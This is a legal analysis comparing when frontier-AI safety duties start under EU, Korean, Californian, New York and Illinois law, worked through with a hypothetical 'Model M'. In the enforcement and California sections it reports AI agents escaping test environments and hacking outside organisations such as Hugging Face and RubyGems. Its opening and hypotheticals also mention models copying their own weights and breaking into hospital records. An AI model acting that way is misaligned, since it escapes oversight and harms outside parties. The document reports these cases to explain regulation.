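Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, including by red-teaming; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. The Commission counts serious security breaches as incidents, including cases where a model copies its own weights out of the developer's control. Korea's 2026 draft Notice leaves out such near misses.

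Providers can show compliance by following the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues. A provider that does not sign the code must show compliance another way and can expect more requests for information.

Signatories to the code commit to having a written safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission. While they develop the model, they run lighter tests at points they choose in advance, such as each time training compute reaches a certain level. They carry out the full risk assessment before major deployment decisions, which, according to CSET, include releasing a model in the EU and significantly updating an existing one. They then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable and whether to proceed. They also send a report on the model's risks and safeguards to the AI Office, the part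 of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The law firm BCLP describes this Model Report as due before the signatory places the model on the market.

### A law about markets and a lifecycle that starts earlier

Several provisions suggest that the EU AI Act does not apply to a model until its release. The Act defines a provider as a company that places a model on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market". Article 2(8) also exempts research, testing and development before that point.

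Other provisions refer to earlier stages. Article 52(1) requires notice of a model that has not yet reached the threshold, and Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. Two recitals call for measures along the entire lifecycle. The European Commission considers the lifecycle to begin at the start of the large pre-training run and to include everything the provider later does to the model, before or after release. It concludes that providers must assess and mitigate systemic risk continuously throughout the lifecycle.

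The provisions are consistent if the risk duties take effect on release but cover the model's whole lifecycle. A recital supports this reading by providing that the exclusion for prototypes does not affect the duty to comply once the company places the model on the market. A developer that plans a release would then have to do the work during training, because it cannot do it afterwards. But the Commission could not penalise a failure to assess risks until the release, and a developer that abandoned the model would have no risk duties for it.

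This reading accounts for more of the text than the Commission's, though it leaves the advance notice as an exception. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the matter. Korean law has much the same problem, but MSIT, unlike the Commission, has not published its answer.

### Model M under EU law

Suppose Model M's developer plans to launch it in the EU on 1 September 2027, the same day as in Korea. The compute budget totals 3.1 x 10^26 FLOP. If the developer approves that budget on 1 February, the notice is due by 15 February, two weeks before training starts. If it makes its first estimate on 28 February, the day before training starts, the notice is due by 14 March. M passes 10^25 FLOP on 3 March, the third day of training, so a developer that had made no estimate would still have to notify by 17 March.

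The table compares the Commission's reading with the one on which the risk duties become enforceable only at release.

| Stage | Owed on the Commission's reading | Enforceable on the release reading |
|---|---|---|
| Planning, to 28 February | Estimate of compute; notice within two weeks of knowing that M will pass | The same notice |
| Training, 1 March to 29 May | Risk assessment and mitigation, security, incident reports | Only the notice |
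| Internal use, June to August | The same duties | Nothing more, unless the use itself counts as placing M on the market |
| Release, 1 September | The same duties; Model Report from code signatories | All the duties, including for the earlier stages |
| Fine-tuning, December | New assessment before a significant update | The same |
| Withdrawal, 2029 | Duties until M's retirement | The same |

M reaches most of the stages at which the code expects tests while it is still being trained. If a test in April showed that M could help design a pathogen, a signatory would have to reassess the risk and decide whether to continue. The company makes that decision, and the code does not require it to wait for the European Commission. The Commission encourages informal contact during training so that problems come up before the planned release.

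After the launch, the developer has to monitor how people use M and report serious incidents. Under the code, signatories are also expected to update the Model Reports for their most capable models at least every six months, so the first update would be due by 1 March 2028.

Because this developer is Korean, it must also appoint a representative in the EU before the launch. It will have notified the European Commission about the model by mid-March, but it need not report the model to the Korean government until 29 June or 1 December, depending on how one reads Article 32.

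### Internal use

During the summer, only the developer's employees use M. Under the Commission's reading, the duties already apply because M is in the middle of its lifecycle and the developer intends to release it. A model that its developer never intends to release is a harder case.

The guidelines cover part of that case. Their examples of placing a model on the market include using it internally for processes "essential for providing a product or service to third parties", or in ways that affect people's rights in the Union. A company that used M to screen loan applicants in France would therefore come under the duties even if no customer had access to M. A company that distilled M into a small model and sold only that one in the EU might too, since it could hardly have made the product without M. The Korean Act probably does not cover this second arrangement.

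The example is open to challenge because the Act defines making a model available as supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, and a company that uses its own model may not have supplied it to anyone. The Commission's best support is a recital that exempts purely internal processes only if they are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights. The same recital adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". Read literally, that would cover every internal use, but the Commission has not gone that far.

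A developer that uses M only to do research on its next model is probably outside the Act. Under the guidelines, developers must notify if they are training a model "with a view to placing" it on the market, so a company that had firmly decided against release would not need to notify either. Companies rarely rule out release before a $400 million training run, and one that did but later changed its mind would have two weeks from that day to notify.

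### Differences from Korea and common ground

The EU's threshold is a tenth of Korea's and covers more companies. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter expected the chapter to apply to about five to 15 companies, according to their statement on a website run by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI. The Korean government counted no covered models in January 2026.

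The larger difference is that the Commission gets advance notice of a model and Korea does not. The Commission can therefore prepare months before the public sees the model. Even if the company tells the Commission nothing else, officials have a name and a date to ask about.

The AI Office alone supervises general-purpose models in all 27 EU member states (Simmons & Simmons, *AI View*, 2026), so a developer sends one notice and deals with one authority. Korea also has a single authority, but MSIT has yet to set up a routine for checking what companies submit. People who work with AI providers can report to the AI Office through a confidential tool (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026), and Korea's Act has no equivalent. The EU's code of practice is also far more detailed than anything MSIT has issued on Article 32, though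 neither the code nor MSIT's guidelines are binding.

Neither law requires a licence to train a model. The developer of Model M can begin its run on 1 March whether or not the Commission has read its EU notice. The Commission also does not have to approve a Model Report before release. Both laws rely on the developer to manage risk over the model's life and on an authority that can intervene afterwards. The Commission can order a model off the market, while MSIT has only a general power to halt a violation.

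### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This later deadline covers Grok 4 if xAI made it available in the EU when it launched in July 2025. The Commission does not require these providers to retrain a model if they cannot redo past work. Developers of older models in Korea have no similar assurance.

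Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information, test models and require safety measures. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with providers as the first choice and formal powers as the next step if those fall short. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. Simmons & Simmons put the number of requests at over 30. The Commission did not name the recipients. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said some developers received no request because the Commission had already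 been in close dialogue with them.

The question of when the duties begin soon arose in practice. During the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model broke into three outside organisations. In September the Commission told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the risk duties run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. The AI Office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient and had sent them requests for information.

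Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, objected that the AI Act does not apply to development and testing, and called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one that its developer had put into service. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes an unnamed Commission official who conceded part of the point, saying "We won't enforce in the testing phase". But the official argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

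That position is narrower than the guidelines and hard to find in the EU Act, since an escape is not a commercial supply. The testing exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but the EU Act defines those as tests of a system for its intended purpose, which describes a planned trial better than an accidental escape. A rule based on effects is closer to Article 4 of the Korean Act, which the Future of Privacy Forum reads as possibly reaching companies that affect the Korean market without placing a system on it.

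The Commission can more safely argue that, because OpenAI and Anthropic already sell powerful models in the EU, it may ask how they secure and supervise those models. It would learn much from their answers about how they contain their tests. It could also wait until a company releases the model that escaped and then treat the escape as part of that model's lifecycle.

According to Soares, the Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when its models got out of a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a software package repository. If that report was due for a model still in testing, the duty to report incidents already applies before release. The Commission could not impose fines in May, so the failure has not yet led to a ruling on this question.

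As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have found a violation or imposed a fine. It is short of staff, with only 36 people in its evaluation unit when its enforcement powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

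Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, said on 11 September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Those measures work only on models already on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider could answer even a recall by saying it had shut the model down and moved to another. Pandit wants regulators to spell out which safeguards they can require in advance, such as cutting a model off from the internet until its developer has fixed the problem.

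## When the duties of California, New York and Illinois begin

The three American states with frontier AI laws avoid most of the EU's dispute over unreleased models because their laws bind a company once it has begun to train a large enough model, whether or not anyone outside the company can use it. California's law, SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, and both copy most of California's wording.

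### California's trigger

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's database copy of the statute, defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" and has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold of 10^26 operations. A frontier model is a foundation model whose training passed that threshold. Foundation models are general-purpose models with broad training data, so the law does not cover the weather-forecasting system in the earlier example, whatever its size.

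Because intention counts, a developer that starts a run planned to use 3 x 10^26 operations is a frontier developer from the first day. A developer that plans to use 8 x 10^25 and decides halfway through to continue to 1.2 x 10^26 becomes a frontier developer when it changes the plan. In a dispute, the attorney general would have to prove what the company intended, but the budgets and chip contracts for a run on this scale could serve as evidence.

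The words "has trained" also cover a company that trained one such model in 2025 and has since retired it, whereas Korea's duty might lapse once a model is no longer state of the art. California has no technology or risk condition. On Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI and xAI were therefore frontier developers on the day SB 53 took effect, three weeks before the Korean government said that no existing model met its criteria.

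California limits its heavier duties and its civil penalties to "large" frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The laboratory in the earlier example, which had no revenue and launched a model trained with 2 x 10^26 FLOP, would have had the whole Korean duty at launch, but in California it would have had only the lighter duties until the year after its revenue passed $500 million.

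The trigger may change, because SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to update these definitions. The department must favour definitions that let a developer know before training whether the law will apply, and that outsiders can check. Korea's technology and risk conditions do poorly on both criteria. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) on implementing SB 53, lists the choice of which companies to cover among California's early design decisions.

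### When each Californian duty falls

Under California's SB 53, a large frontier developer must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document on how it manages catastrophic risk. The law gives newly qualifying companies no extra time, so a company needs the framework as soon as it becomes a large frontier developer, which can be the first day of training.

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with certain weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evading control. California's duties therefore cover far fewer risks than Korea's, although they start earlier.

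The framework must cover ten topics, several of which concern unreleased models. They include the security of unreleased weights, risks from internal use, and a review of safeguards when the company decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". SB 53 does not require any particular test during training, but it penalises a large developer that breaks its own framework. If the company has promised to test, each time training compute quadruples, whether a model can help with biological weapons, skipping one of those tests is a violation even if release is months away. However, a company can write a vague framework that is easy to obey. Korea's guidelines are more demanding and include quarterly assessments, but they are not binding.

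The duty most closely tied to release is the transparency report, which a frontier developer must publish before or when it deploys a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Deploying a model means letting an outsider use, change or copy it, or build it into another program. Access mainly for developing or evaluating the model does not count, so a developer can bring in outside safety testers without triggering the report. Korean law has no such rule. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

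California also requires a large frontier developer to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its own models. Summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. They are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

California's duties cover a company that trains a model with 10^27 FLOP and never releases it, which the provision reading of Korea's Act leaves out. If that company distilled the model and sold only the small version, California's duties would still apply to the large one. The duty to summarise "any" assessment may contain a loophole, because a company that has assessed nothing has nothing to summarise. But the company's framework must describe how it assesses the risks of internal use, so a company that did no assessments would probably be in breach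 of its framework.

The duty to report incidents does not depend on release either. Every frontier developer must report within the 15 days or 24 hours described earlier, and the state's reporting form must include a question about whether the incident was associated with internal use. But the definition of an incident limits what must be reported. The theft of model weights, for example, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If nobody was hurt when Model M broke into the Seoul hospital's records in the earlier example, and M did not deceive its developer, California would probably not require a report, even from a developer based in San Francisco.

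Real cases have made this limit a political issue. OpenAI had opposed California's SB 53 but wanted a tougher version after its models escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

Whistleblower protection is the duty that most clearly applies from the first day of a training run. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and it lets them report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior. The provision refers to dangers from a "foundation model" without giving a compute figure, so these employees are protected whether or not the model has passed 10^26 operations. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

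California may soon regulate training more directly. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends state safety standards, with independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Under these recommendations, the state could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI that designs its own successors. Independent testing during training would fill the largest gap in SB 53, which leaves the timing of tests to each company. However, the legislature would have to pass most of the recommendations, and Gavin Newsom leaves office in January 2027.

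### What differs in New York

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act defines a frontier developer in exactly the same words as California's law.

The amended text from the New York State Senate (2026) limits the act to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. If a company trains a model in Texas and nobody in New York works on it, the act therefore covers the model only once it is deployed or operating in New York.

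New York also has a duty that applies before training. A large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the cost of running the scheme. The statement names the company, its main owners and its contact people, but contains nothing about the model. The act does not require officials to assess the model before accepting the statement, so the duty is to register rather than to obtain a licence to train. Registration has opened, and existing large developers have until 1 January 2027 to register. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that the state's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a dedicated unit to enforce the act on 17 November.

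In New York, the 72 hours for reporting an incident start when the developer determines that one has occurred or has enough facts for a reasonable belief. Korea's 2026 draft Notice leaves this starting point open. A developer in New York needs the office's agreement to send its internal-use summaries less often than every three months, while in California it only has to tell the state. New York's act has no whistleblower rules, so an employee there would have to rely on other laws.

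### What differs in Illinois

Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). As enacted, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* describes a frontier developer as a person who "trains, or initiates the training of, a frontier model" with computing power above the threshold. It omits California's wording about computing power the person has used or intends to use.

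A developer could therefore argue that Illinois law does not apply until its model has passed 10^26. That reading would give the word "initiates" almost no effect, since no run passes the threshold at its start. A court would probably reach the same result as in California, but the Illinois text supports that result less clearly.

The Illinois duties begin in two steps. Large developers must register from 1 January 2027, as in New York, and renew every year, but they need not publish a framework until 1 January 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists registration and whistleblower protection as the duties that start in 2027. The statute gives no later date for transparency reports, incident reports or internal-use summaries, so these appear to start in 2027 too. A large developer that releases a model that year must summarise the assessments it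 made under its framework, even though Illinois does not yet require it to have one. In practice it will already have written one for California.

The main addition is a yearly audit. From 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying if that is later, a large developer must hire an independent auditor with no financial interest in the company. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the duties on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries, and can see the unredacted documents. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of it.

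The audit checks compliance, so a developer could pass even if its model is dangerous. It also happens on a fixed schedule, so a company could train, release and replace a model between two audits. Still, it is the only requirement in the three states, or in Korea's guidelines, that an outsider routinely examine what a developer says about itself.

Illinois's law and California's SB 53 both provide for an anonymous internal channel for whistleblowers, in nearly the same words. Davis Wright Tremaine nevertheless cites that channel as the reason Illinois's whistleblower rules are stronger. Illinois adds its emergency management agency as another body to which employees can safely report.

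### Model M under state law

Suppose an American company trains Model M on the same dates as before, in California, with some of the team in New York and Chicago. The company had revenue of $2 billion in 2026, and none of its earlier models passed 10^26 FLOP.

Until 28 February 2027 the developer has no duties in California, because an intention to train does not count there until training has begun. But it must have filed its statements in New York and Illinois by the time it starts training. If it did not file until 1 April, each state could fine it $31,000, at $1,000 a day. At the earlier price of $2 per chip-hour, $31,000 would pay for about nine minutes of M's cluster.

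On 1 March the company becomes a large frontier developer in California and New York, and probably in Illinois. It needs a published framework, and its safety staff have whistleblower protection in California and Illinois. There is some doubt about the framework for the first four weeks, because SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" above the threshold, and M does not cross it until 29 March. The company could argue that it is a frontier developer with no frontier model, so the framework has nothing to apply to. The better answer is that a model in training can count as a frontier model, since otherwise nobody could have "initiated the training of" one.

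Passing the threshold on 29 March removes that doubt but creates no new duty. If the company had abandoned M on day 20, at about 6.9 x 10^25 FLOP, it would have been a frontier developer for nearly three weeks without making a frontier model.

Employees begin to rely on M in June. By then, the framework must describe how the company reviews its safeguards before extensive internal use. If the company reports by calendar quarter, the three states receive its first summary covering M around the end of June, two months before release. Under the provision reading of Korea's law, MSIT might receive nothing until 1 December. The European Commission would have known about M since February or March.

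The company must publish its transparency report by 1 September, the day it releases M. It doesn't need any state's approval and can publish the report at the same time as the model. The December fine-tuning requires a new report only if it substantially modifies M, and the company sets out in its own framework how it decides that. The first Illinois audit follows in 2028. When the company withdraws M in 2029, it is still a frontier developer because it has trained a frontier model, and it must still report incidents involving the stored weights.

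If M's developer trains in Korea and has no staff in the United States, its duties under SB 53 would probably begin instead when it offers M in California on 1 September. SB 53 has no clause on foreign companies, but California courts presume that state statutes do not govern conduct outside the state unless the legislature indicates otherwise. An American developer is in much the same position under Article 4 of the Korean Act.

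### Models that someone else modifies

The missing words in the Illinois definition matter more when a second company modifies a model. In the earlier example, company B adds 2 x 10^25 FLOP to company A's base model, bringing the total above 10^26, and the 2026 draft Notice could put Korea's duty on B.

In California and New York, probably neither company is a frontier developer. The compute total for a model includes the original run and later fine-tuning, so B's finished model may be a frontier model. But the definition of a frontier developer depends on the computing power "the person has used, or intends to use", and B used only 2 x 10^25. The attorney general could argue that B took over A's compute along with A's model, though the wording doesn't easily support that reading.

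In Illinois, B is more exposed. The definition there refers to training a frontier model with computing power that meets the threshold, and the calculation includes the original run, even if someone else carried it out. Read literally, the definition would also cover company C, which removed the safety training from a model already above 10^26, and even a hobbyist who did the same. The legislature almost certainly did not intend to make such hobbyists publish transparency reports, and Illinois could not fine them for failing to, because its civil penalties for breaking these duties apply only to large developers. A court could avoid this result by reading "trains" to cover only the company that supplies most of the compute, but the text does not make that distinction.

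### The five sets of rules compared

In the table, "registration" means the disclosure statement that New York and Illinois require from large developers. The Korean deadlines come from the non-binding guidelines or from BSA's description of the 2026 draft Notice. The state entries assume a large developer that operates in all three states.

| | South Korea | European Union | California | New York | Illinois |
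|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | At least 10^26 FLOP | More than 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption; the Commission can designate smaller models | More than 10^26 operations | Same as California | Same as California |
| Other conditions | Most advanced technology; widespread and significant risk | General-purpose model; provider may try to rebut the presumption | General-purpose model; revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Same as California, plus a link to the state | Same as California |
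| Start of training | Nothing | Notice within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass; uncertain whether risk duties bind yet | Whistleblower protection; framework, though uncertain until the model passes 10^26 | Registration beforehand; framework, with the same uncertainty | Registration beforehand and whistleblower protection, both uncertain until the model passes 10^26; framework from 2028 |
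| Passing the threshold | Uncertain: full duty on the training reading, nothing on the provision reading | Notice within two weeks at the latest; risk duties still uncertain | No new duty | No new duty | No new duty, but the developer is now clearly covered |
| Internal use | Uncertain: the readings conflict | Uncertain, unless the use is essential to a service or affects people's rights, when the Commission treats it as placing on the market | Risk summaries every three months; incident reports | Same as California | Same as California |
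| Release | Full duty; first results within three months (guidelines) | Full duty; Model Report from code signatories | Public transparency report before or at release | Same as California | Same as California |
| After release | New results within a month if risk rises (guidelines); incident reports within 24 hours (draft) | Continuing risk management; incident reports without undue delay | New report for a substantially modified version; incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | Same, but 72 hours in place of 15 days | Same as New York, plus yearly audits from 2028 |
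| Modification by others | Modifier, if its change makes the AI covered (draft); uncertain if the AI was already covered | Modifier, if it uses more than a third of the original compute; the base developer keeps its own duties | Uncertain: probably only a modifier that itself uses more than 10^26 operations | Uncertain, as in California | Uncertain: possibly any modifier of a model whose total passes 10^26 |
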